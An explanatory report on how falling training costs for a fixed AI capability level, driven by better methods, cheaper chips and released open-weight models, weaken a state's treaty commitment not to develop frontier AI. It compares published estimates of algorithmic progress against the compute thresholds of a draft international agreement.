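# How the falling cost of reaching a fixed AI capability level erodes a state's renunciation of frontier AI

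## What a state renounces, and how the option can return without a violation

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A state renounces it by committing not to develop AI above a stated level, much as many states have renounced nuclear or biological weapons. But physics largely fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the computing, money and skill needed to build an AI system of a given ability have fallen year after year. A state can therefore keep its promise fully and still, some years later, be much closer to being able to build what it renounced.

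### Proposals without a treaty

As of December 2026, no treaty in force contains such a promise. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on AI as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. The convention had 21 signatories in June 2026, and the Council of Europe announced that the European Union had ratified it in May. It covers the use of AI in keeping with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable a system may be.

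A ceiling would mean little without the United States and China, and they have agreed to less than a ceiling. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who made that understanding public, also said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead, AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

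Calls for something stronger are growing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing development, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They did not ask for a halt or a pause, The Decoder noted in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Miotti (2026) calls for an outright ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

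The most useful text on what a renouncing state would sign is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley, because it puts figures on what the state would give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop states and companies from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to do it safely. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and a reader may also doubt their view of the danger, but the figures are useful here regardless.

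Most of those figures are amounts of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Under the draft, states may not permit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, so the ban would begin slightly below the near-frontier models of 2025.

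The second limit bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is a quantity of AI chips with the same computing speed as one Nvidia H100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. One H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a cluster of sixteen, working at half that rate, would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest cluster allowed outside monitoring is therefore too slow to carry out a forbidden run in any reasonable time. The draft also restricts research into better general-purpose AI methods.

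### What the state keeps

A state that accepted all this would still have its AI chips, which would keep running existing models in monitored data centres. It would also still have its researchers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world have the skills to advance the frontier, and a research ban changes what those people work on but leaves them with their knowledge. Published papers would remain in libraries and on hard drives.

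A state bound by the draft could also keep using open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and modify. It could not train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B afresh, for example, but it could go on using both. This is possible because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a handful to run. The weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive, so even a state that sincerely deleted a model would struggle to prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

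Chips, people, methods and models make up the state's latent option, which is its remaining ability to build the renounced capability if it changes its mind. Breakout time measures the strength of that option. It is the time between the state's decision to abandon the commitment and the point when it reaches the renounced capability. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it was central to the debate over the 2015 Iran deal.

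Scher and colleagues raise breakout time as an objection to their own plan. Because AI chips would still exist, a state that decided to violate the agreement might succeed quickly and leave others little time to stop it. If the parties instead dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft keeps the chips so that people can continue using today's AI, and relies on verification and the threat of enforcement to manage the risk. That bargain is defensible when the agreement is signed, but whether it remains so depends on how the latent option changes afterwards.

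### A model of falling cost

Building the best AI model in the world has become more expensive as the frontier moves, but building a model as good as the best one of some earlier year has become cheaper. That earlier model's performance is an example of a fixed capability level, a level of AI performance held constant so that the cost of reaching it can be compared across years. A renunciation applies to a level set at a particular date, so its durability depends on the cost of reaching that fixed level.

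Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model that connects the two. A developer invests a sum of money, i. Hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, turns that money into a compute budget, b:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency then turns the compute budget into performance, p. It stands for how much a developer can get out of a given number of operations with the methods of the day:

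p = f_a(b)

Putting the first equation into the second gives performance as a function of money:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve with time. Newer chips perform more operations for the same money, and newer methods get more performance from the same number of operations. An improvement in either makes a given level of performance cost less, which is the access effect, and lets a given budget achieve more, which is the performance effect. On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, both effects are the same shift of the curve, seen as a move left at a fixed level of performance or a move up at a fixed budget.

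Suppose a capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train and a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, so the training run costs $1 million. Better methods that halve the compute required would cut the cost to $500,000, as would chips that double the operations per dollar. Both together would cut it to $250,000, because the gains multiply. This drop in the cost of a fixed capability is the access effect. The performance effect is that a developer who still spends $1 million gets a model that would previously have cost $4 million.

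The model shows which way the curve moves, but how fast it moves has to be measured. Pilz and colleagues give the historical example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs long used to test image recognition. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on it cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Recognising photographs is too narrow a task to be the subject of a treaty, but the cost of training early language models followed a similar course. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

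The same improvements help the leaders too. Pilz and colleagues imagine a "Capability X" that no one can yet afford. The largest investor reaches it first, then a mid-sized developer, and finally an individual, by which time the largest investor has moved on to something better. A renouncing state resembles the mid-sized developer, except that it holds back because of its promise rather than its budget. The money saved may hardly matter to a rich state. It matters more that a cheaper project needs fewer chips or less time, which leaves other states less to notice. The access effect alone does not determine how much an old capability is worth once rivals have passed it.

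Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance from its capabilities. Performance is an objective measurement, such as a language model's error in predicting the next word. Capabilities are what the model can do in the world, such as solving programming problems. Performance tends to improve smoothly with compute, while capabilities can appear abruptly and are hard to predict. States worry about capabilities, but inspectors can count chips and operations. A limit in FLOP therefore restricts capabilities only indirectly, through the effect of compute on performance and of performance on capabilities. Scher and colleagues set their threshold low because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

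### How the distance shrinks while the state complies

When the parties sign an agreement, they set a compute limit that they believe is safely below what the capability they fear would require. As methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models. Unless the parties lower the limit, the models it permits get closer to that capability, even though no one has broken a rule.

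Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the feared capability takes 10²⁵ FLOP when the parties sign. A ceiling of 10²⁴ leaves a tenfold margin. Once methods have improved tenfold, a training run at the ceiling reaches the capability, and the inspectors will approve it unless they object on other grounds. After a further hundredfold improvement, the capability takes 10²² FLOP, and the draft requires no approval for runs below that level. According to Barnett, a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models trained below the threshold are harmless. Progress in methods undermines both conditions.

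Cheaper hardware, by contrast, does not loosen a limit set in FLOP or H100-equivalents, because FLOP counts operations and H100-equivalents measure computing speed, whatever the price. A limit in dollars would allow more computing as chip prices fell. Cheaper chips do enlarge the latent option, because a state can lawfully build more computing power in its monitored data centres for the same money and use it for forbidden training on the day it breaks out. A hidden cluster also costs less to assemble.

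Released models are the third cause, and they bypass both functions. In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that developers have only the capabilities they train themselves. They drop that assumption later in the paper, noting that a developer who publishes an AI model's parameters lets others skip the investment altogether and cannot undo the release. A foreign company's release can therefore give a renouncing state, in an afternoon, what it had promised not to develop, and an agreement that restricts only training would not forbid the download.

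These causes also differ in how far governments can undo them. Barnett rates continued progress in methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. These ratings are judgements, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because inspectors can in principle find and seize a chip, whereas they cannot recall a published technique.

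The argument holds only if someone keeps making the improvements and they reach the renouncing state. Its short form tends to leave out this condition, and neither part is guaranteed. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues take this change as a sign that new methods increasingly stay inside the leading companies. Access to hardware is also uneven. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, which AsiaOne described as second-tier. Each state in effect has its own f_a and f_h, which can lag well behind the best in the world.

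An agreement can also limit the improvements themselves. Scher and colleagues would restrict research because a cap on computing alone would let capabilities keep rising through better methods. If nearly every state joined and the restriction held, the latent option would grow slowly. A state that renounces frontier AI on its own gets no such protection, since laboratories and chipmakers elsewhere continue their work, and whatever they publish, sell or release adds to the option the state has given up.

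## How fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

Barnett notes that published estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from 3× to 60× a year. If a treaty caps training compute at a tenth of what a feared capability now requires, better methods close that gap in about two years at the lowest rate and in less than seven months at the highest.

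The estimates differ partly because researchers use different methods. Some collect data on as many models as they can find, fit an equation relating compute, capability and date, and use it to calculate the yearly improvement. Others pick a capability level and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. Both groups usually call the result "algorithmic progress", although it also includes gains from better training data.

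### Fitting an equation to many models

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on the same standard collections of English text. They measured performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.

They began with a scaling law, an equation derived from experiments. It predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

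L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B, α and β are constants. A bigger model or more text lowers the loss. To let methods improve over time, they replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with the calendar year Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

N_eff = N · exp(α′(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · exp(β′(Y − Y₀))

A later model with a billion parameters is thus equivalent to a larger model from an earlier year. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the required compute falls at the sum of the growth rates of N_eff and D_eff.

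Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared some 90 versions of the equation. In the version they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which most writers round to 3, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

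The result covers only pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and only up to 2023. It leaves out post-training, the later work that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a system that reasons step by step. Extending the trend across 2014 to 2023 would imply that the compute required fell by a factor of about 22,000, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a huge one.

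Loss on encyclopaedia articles is also far from what a treaty would care about. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, come closer, but models soon score near 100% on them, so no single benchmark covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale. They gave each model m a capability C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and assumed that

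score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. Fitting the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, publishes a rescaled and regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

That fit doesn't use compute, so estimating efficiency takes another step. Within a family of models built with similar methods and data, capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Newer models score higher than their compute alone would predict, and the slope of that line can be used to convert the surplus into the compute saved. The main estimate was a 6× saving a year, with intervals across model families reaching from 2× to 50×. Most of that uncertainty comes from the slope, which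 was estimated from only twelve models across three generations of Meta's Llama, so the final rate is less secure than the large collection of scores might suggest.

### Following the cheapest model at each date

The direct method requires a release date, a test score and an estimate of training compute for each model, but no equation linking capability to compute. Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, used it on models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averages ten benchmarks.

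For example, 31 models in Scher's main dataset had an index score of at least 30, the earliest dating from 24 December 2024. Five of them, including the earliest, set a new low for the compute used to reach that score, the last on 10 September 2025. Scher fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those five models' compute against date. The line falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, or about 17×. The other 26 models don't affect it. The five models span only eight and a half months, over which the line falls about sevenfold, so the annual figure assumes that the same pace would have continued for a full year.

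Scher repeated this for scores from 5 to 65 in steps of five. Twelve of these levels had enough models to fit a line. Across them, the median fall in training compute was 16× a year, while a mean weighted toward the levels he trusted was 57×, which the title rounds to "60×". For the following year, Scher expected 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

He checked the result against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Its training took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, plus a tenth for post-training). Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an eleventh as much, partly because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. With step-by-step reasoning switched on,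 the newer model outperformed the older one.

An elevenfold saving in seven and a half months corresponds to about 47× a year. One pair of models cannot establish a general rate, especially since Scher chose this pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time. But the pair shows how such savings could weaken a treaty's compute limit. The older model took far more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would have banned its training run. The newer, better model took less than that, so a state bound by the draft could have trained it with approval and monitoring.

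### Objections to the direct estimate

The lines rest on very few points. The line at a score of 50 had only two and gave a fall of 2× a year, while the line at 45 gave a fall of 30,000×. In a more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold improvement every month, or 5¹² a year. Scher replied that he had no confidence in any exact figure, but that only three of his twelve levels showed a fall of less than tenfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues had tried the same method in an appendix. They found a central estimate of about 10×, with results from 2× to 400×, and judged the method less reliable than their main approach. Scher was unpersuaded because the main approach depended on the twelve Llama models.

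A wasteful model can also make the decline look too fast if it sets the starting point. One critic argued that Scher's fast rates came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Grok 3 starts the line at a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of progress in methods. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean dropped from 57× to 44×, but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim that those models drove the result. This is a good reason to prefer the median. Missing models remain a problem, however, because developers such as OpenAI often disclose too little for anyone to estimate their compute. If there were a reliable figure for OpenAI's o1, it might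 have replaced Grok 3 as the starting point and made the line less steep.

Newer models may also look better than they are because their developers tuned them for the tests, or because test questions leaked into the training data. Scher accepted this as an important limitation. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for such inflation in scores on a 2025 mathematics contest. They compared these with scores on an older mathematics test, using 90 results from models released before and after the contest. The later models did slightly better on the contest than expected, but the difference could easily have been chance. This is mildly reassuring about that one test, but it doesn't rule out modest inflation.

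The compute figures mostly omit post-training. Scher thought it added less than a tenth for the vast majority of his models, but acknowledged that Grok 4 used a great deal. His data also omit the compute models use to answer questions. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps, which moves part of the compute from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B produced about 60 million tokens on the index tests, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B. Scher estimated that running the tests cost $38 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and $3.40 for Qwen2.5-72B.

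He considered such costs small compared with the budgets of dangerous actors, and cited an experiment in which AI systems developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. His critic answered that the cost of running a model does matter for the hardest tasks it can usefully do. Both points have merit, but they concern the total cost of using a capability. A treaty limit on training compute does not count the compute used to run the model afterwards, so a developer who shifts work from training to running the model gets more capability under the same limit.

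Zhang and colleagues pose a more serious challenge to any single rate of decline. Using results for several thousand open-weight models, they estimated the best score that developers could reach at each amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether later models beat it. On four of six benchmarks, covering knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, the best score at a given amount of compute hardly changed from one period to the next, so the compute needed to reach that score hardly fell. On difficult mathematics, the best score kept rising, mostly among the models with the most compute.

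Zhang and colleagues found larger changes when they compared models of the same size. Over the period covered by the data, the estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics test and from 15% to 52% on a broad test of knowledge. These figures hold the number of parameters constant but not the training compute, so some of the gain may come from training small models for longer. The results still give good reason to expect faster progress in some abilities than in others. An agreement's thresholds may therefore go out of date sooner if they are meant to limit mathematical or programming skill than if they are meant to limit specialised knowledge.

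### Reviews in 2026

Anson Ho, the first author of both statistical studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was 10× a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He called the evidence shoddy and defended only a rough rate of "several times a year", because quite different methods and individual cases support it. For example, Epoch AI derived an improvement of 2× to 5× a year by comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute but did much better on a well-known test of general knowledge. The review also gives a wider interval for the 2024 study, 1.5× to 64×, after an update to the data.

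Ho took seriously a criticism that could sharply lower the 2024 estimate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the fitted equation treats all laboratories as equally good at any given date. But some have better methods, and they know this when they decide how much data to use. If the better laboratories need less data to get good results and so use less, models trained on little data will do surprisingly well, and the fit will underestimate how much data helps. It will then attribute improvements that came from more data to the passing of time.

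The constant β in the scaling law measures how much data helps, and the estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to β. Experiments that hold methods fixed put β at about 0.37, while the 2024 study found about 0.04. If the higher value is right, the study overestimated the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting this would divide the exponential growth rate by nine, not the yearly multiple, so 3× a year would become about 1.1×, and compute requirements would take more than six years to halve.

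Whitfill called this a first-pass calculation and listed it as suggestive evidence only, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The fit would instead understate progress if the laboratories with the best methods also gather the most data. In his simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% or 93%, depending on which of the two patterns he assumed. The criticism makes the 2024 figure much less precise but does not provide a better one. Its ninefold correction does not apply to Scher's estimate, because the direct method never uses β.

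The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, gives a narrower range. It puts the improvement at 3× a year and says that existing studies cannot rule out 2× to 6×. That is almost the same interval that the 2024 study originally reported for pre-training alone. Yet the report also finds that capability gains increasingly come from post-training, so its range is probably too narrow for current models. It adds that progress at the upper bound would cut compute needs by 10 to 100 times by 2030. But four years at 6× would cut them by about 1,300 times, and a cut of 10 to 100 times over the same period corresponds to roughly 2× to 3× a year.

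The newest pooled estimate is also low, at about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli (2026) combined four earlier estimates to produce it in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He gave half the weight to the falling price of running models because he was estimating how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. The other half went to studies of training over roughly the decade to 2023. None of the four estimates tracks which recent model reached a given level with the least training compute, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to how quickly others could train a model to match a known capability.

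| Estimate | What it covers | Fall per year | Range | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× | 28 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pre-training, benchmark scores | 6× | 2× to 50× | 15 months |
| MIRI (Scher's overall view) | Matching known capabilities | 20× | 2× to 200× | 9 months |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 12 months |
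| Bengio and colleagues | Summary of published studies | 3× | 2× to 6× | 25 months |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the efficiency of running models | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 30 months |

The ranges in the table represent different kinds of uncertainty. Several of the six estimates also share data and authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent results would be. For recent models, Epoch AI's 10× is a reasonable working figure, but a negotiator who relied on it would still need a plan for 3× and for 50×.

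### A forecast whose date has passed

In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used the least training compute of any model with an index score of at least 65, about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth as much, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The critic who had questioned the role of Grok 3 forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an interval from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. This forecast implies a fall of almost 13× in a year, so the two disagreed more about the quality of the method than about the likely outcome.

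The deadline has passed, and nobody seems to have published a result. Scher expected Artificial Analysis to change the tests in its index over time, so a fair comparison would need scores on the version he used rather than current scores. It would also need a reliable compute figure for the winning model, because the method always selects the model with the lowest estimate, and one mistaken figure can decide the result.

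Even if the forecast had clearly succeeded, it would not have ruled out the slower estimates. If the required compute fell by a factor of 3 each year, the cheapest model in September 2026 would have needed about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is inside Scher's interval but just outside his critic's. For now, the forecast is not evidence for or against the fast rates.

As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the group's work, included no newer estimate of how fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls. The available figures therefore describe models released up to the end of 2025. AI companies have since reported that AI is speeding up their research, as Tadepalli notes, so it is risky to assume that the rate has stayed the same.

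### Why catch-up progress is the relevant rate

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring two different quantities. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities nobody has reached before. Scher set out to measure catch-up progress, whereas much of the earlier literature focused more on frontier progress.

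Frontier progress is harder to observe. Measuring it properly would require training a model with 2012 methods and today's compute, which nobody has done. Researchers usually estimate how much of the growth in capability came from more compute and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists infer productivity growth, and adds that many past improvements helped mainly in very large training runs. A laboratory with a fixed amount of compute might therefore gain much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest.

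Followers have advantages the leader lacked. They know that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. They can also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This makes an existing capability cheaper to reproduce but does little to create a new one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that shared technical progress had raised the efficiency of language models only 7.5× over the period studied, while the compute needed for modest capabilities had fallen by up to 8,000×.

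Whether to include distilled models in the data also depends on this distinction. Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because a distilled model's training compute does not include the compute used to train its teacher. Scher kept them in. Excluding them makes sense for studying the frontier, but a state that breaks out of an agreement can use any teacher it can get access to, without repeating that teacher's training.

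If a state changes its mind after foreign laboratories have reached the capability level it renounced, it only has to reproduce a known result, and catch-up progress determines how much compute it needs. The debate over whether AI will accelerate its own development centers on frontier progress, so using a rate from that debate could make the renunciation look years more durable than it is.

If nobody has reached that level, there is nothing to catch up with, and the rate of frontier progress determines how soon a permitted training run could reach the forbidden capability. Once any laboratory in the world reaches it, the compute that everyone else needs falls at the faster catch-up rate.

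## Where the efficiency gains come from and who can use them

Catch-up rates measure how fast the cost of reaching a fixed capability level falls, using the cheapest model at each date, whoever trained it. A state that has stopped developing frontier AI benefits from that fall only if it can obtain the methods and data behind it, and if they work with the compute it has. Published papers describe some of the gains, but others depend on data or know-how that companies keep private, and some appear only in very large training runs.

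### Gains that grow with scale

Most estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho, Denain and colleagues built this assumption into their main estimate and left testing it to later work. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues questioned it in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They separated methods that help at any scale from methods that help mainly at large scale, to find out whether restricting hardware would also hold back progress.

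Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) report the most direct test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the older type that transformers began to replace in 2017. They trained small versions of both on the same text and recorded how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The transformer was 6.3× as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26× as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

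The advantage grows because a transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. For both types, the results fit a scaling law of the form

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute and 1.9 is the loss that no amount of training removes. The exponent α is 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows with its compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. Between 10¹⁵ and 10²³ FLOP there are eight such increases, which turn an advantage of 6× into one of several thousand.

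The other large gain came from correcting a rule, published by a team at OpenAI in 2020, for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that the rule produced models that were too big and trained on too little text. The correction makes almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues calculated that it cuts the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

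Other inventions added little. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern components with older ones. A newer way of representing word order gave a gain of 1.44×, for example, and a newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave 1.17×. Four such improvements would have given 3.43× if their effects multiplied, but together they gave only 1.33×. Their benefit also hardly changed with scale.

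Adding a published estimate for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, brought the total gain over LSTMs to 21,400× at 2025 compute levels. The transformer accounts for 846× of this and the corrected rule for almost 10×, which leaves about 2.5× for everything else. For 2012 to 2023 the total was 6,930×, or 2.23× a year, close to the 2.7× a year that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had found with their fitted equation. But much of what looked like a steady flow of new methods was the growing benefit of the transformer and the corrected rule as developers used more compute.

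### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, but those with LSTMs stopped below 10¹⁷. Epoch AI called it heroic to extrapolate the results five orders of magnitude to 10²³ FLOP, and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated more than six.

A revised version of the paper lowers the total for 2023 to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, the total ranges from 485× to 35,860×, assuming the curves still pass through the results measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, the range is 17× to 2.16 million×. Over eleven years, the narrower range corresponds to between 1.75× and 2.6× a year, so the yearly rate varies less than the total.

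Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on how to scale them, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. The transformers' growing advantage is well supported over the range they measured, but its size at 10²³ FLOP is close to a guess.

The gains from other methods may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models keeps growing with compute. The benefit is 7× at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant 2×. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced today's reasoning models, works poorly in small models. A model has to solve some problems before training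 can reinforce its successes, but nobody has cleanly measured how much this limits small models.

### What scale dependence means under a compute ceiling

Forethought calculated how much efficiency would have risen between 2017 and 2025 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. It would have risen 155× instead of 21,400×, or about 1.9× a year instead of 3.5×. Almost all of the 155× comes from the one-time switch to transformers. Forethought concludes that a fixed limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual estimate of 3× a year suggests, and that this weakens the case for research restrictions like those in the draft treaty.

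This is a fair point about fixed limits, but a renouncing state could use far more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Sixteen H100s working at half speed perform that many operations in about two minutes. The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about five times the 2 × 10²³ FLOP for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 21,400× gain. A state training at the ceiling would therefore keep all of that gain and miss only the further benefit that developers elsewhere get by training above the ceiling.

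The measured efficiency gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but it does not improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers. The second comparison is the relevant one for a treaty because today's frontier models are transformers. The compute figures behind the ceiling already include the transformer's advantage, so that advantage cannot lower them again.

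For the same reason, the switch from LSTMs cannot explain the fast catch-up rates of recent years. Scher's data covered models from 2023 to 2025, when transformers were already standard and the 2022 correction was public. The compute needed for a given score still fell by a median of 16× a year, so most of that decline must have other causes.

### Better training data

Better training data is the leading candidate for the source of the efficiency gains. In *Most Algorithmic Progress Is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having almost the same architecture. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included a great deal of artificially generated mathematics, code and questions much like those used to test models. Qwen3's training set was also larger, so the comparison does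 not isolate the effect of data quality. Millidge adds that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from AI laboratories.

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one collection of web text and measured only loss, so their experiments could not show how better data improves performance on tasks. A co-author made this point in reply to Millidge's argument.

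In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment close to the one Millidge proposed to settle the matter. They picked representative published training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed by 12×, and newer recipes reduced it by 3.7×. Multiplying these figures would give 44×, but the combined improvement they measured was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, so the two gains evidently overlap.

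These were tiny models, and Patel and Han suspect that carefully chosen text matters less for large ones, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. Some evidence from larger runs suggests the choice of text still matters. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Their average scores on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1, depending on which of three public datasets Nvidia used. That spread was wider than the gain from the new architectural component the paper was testing. The draft treaty would allow a run of this size, with approval and monitoring.

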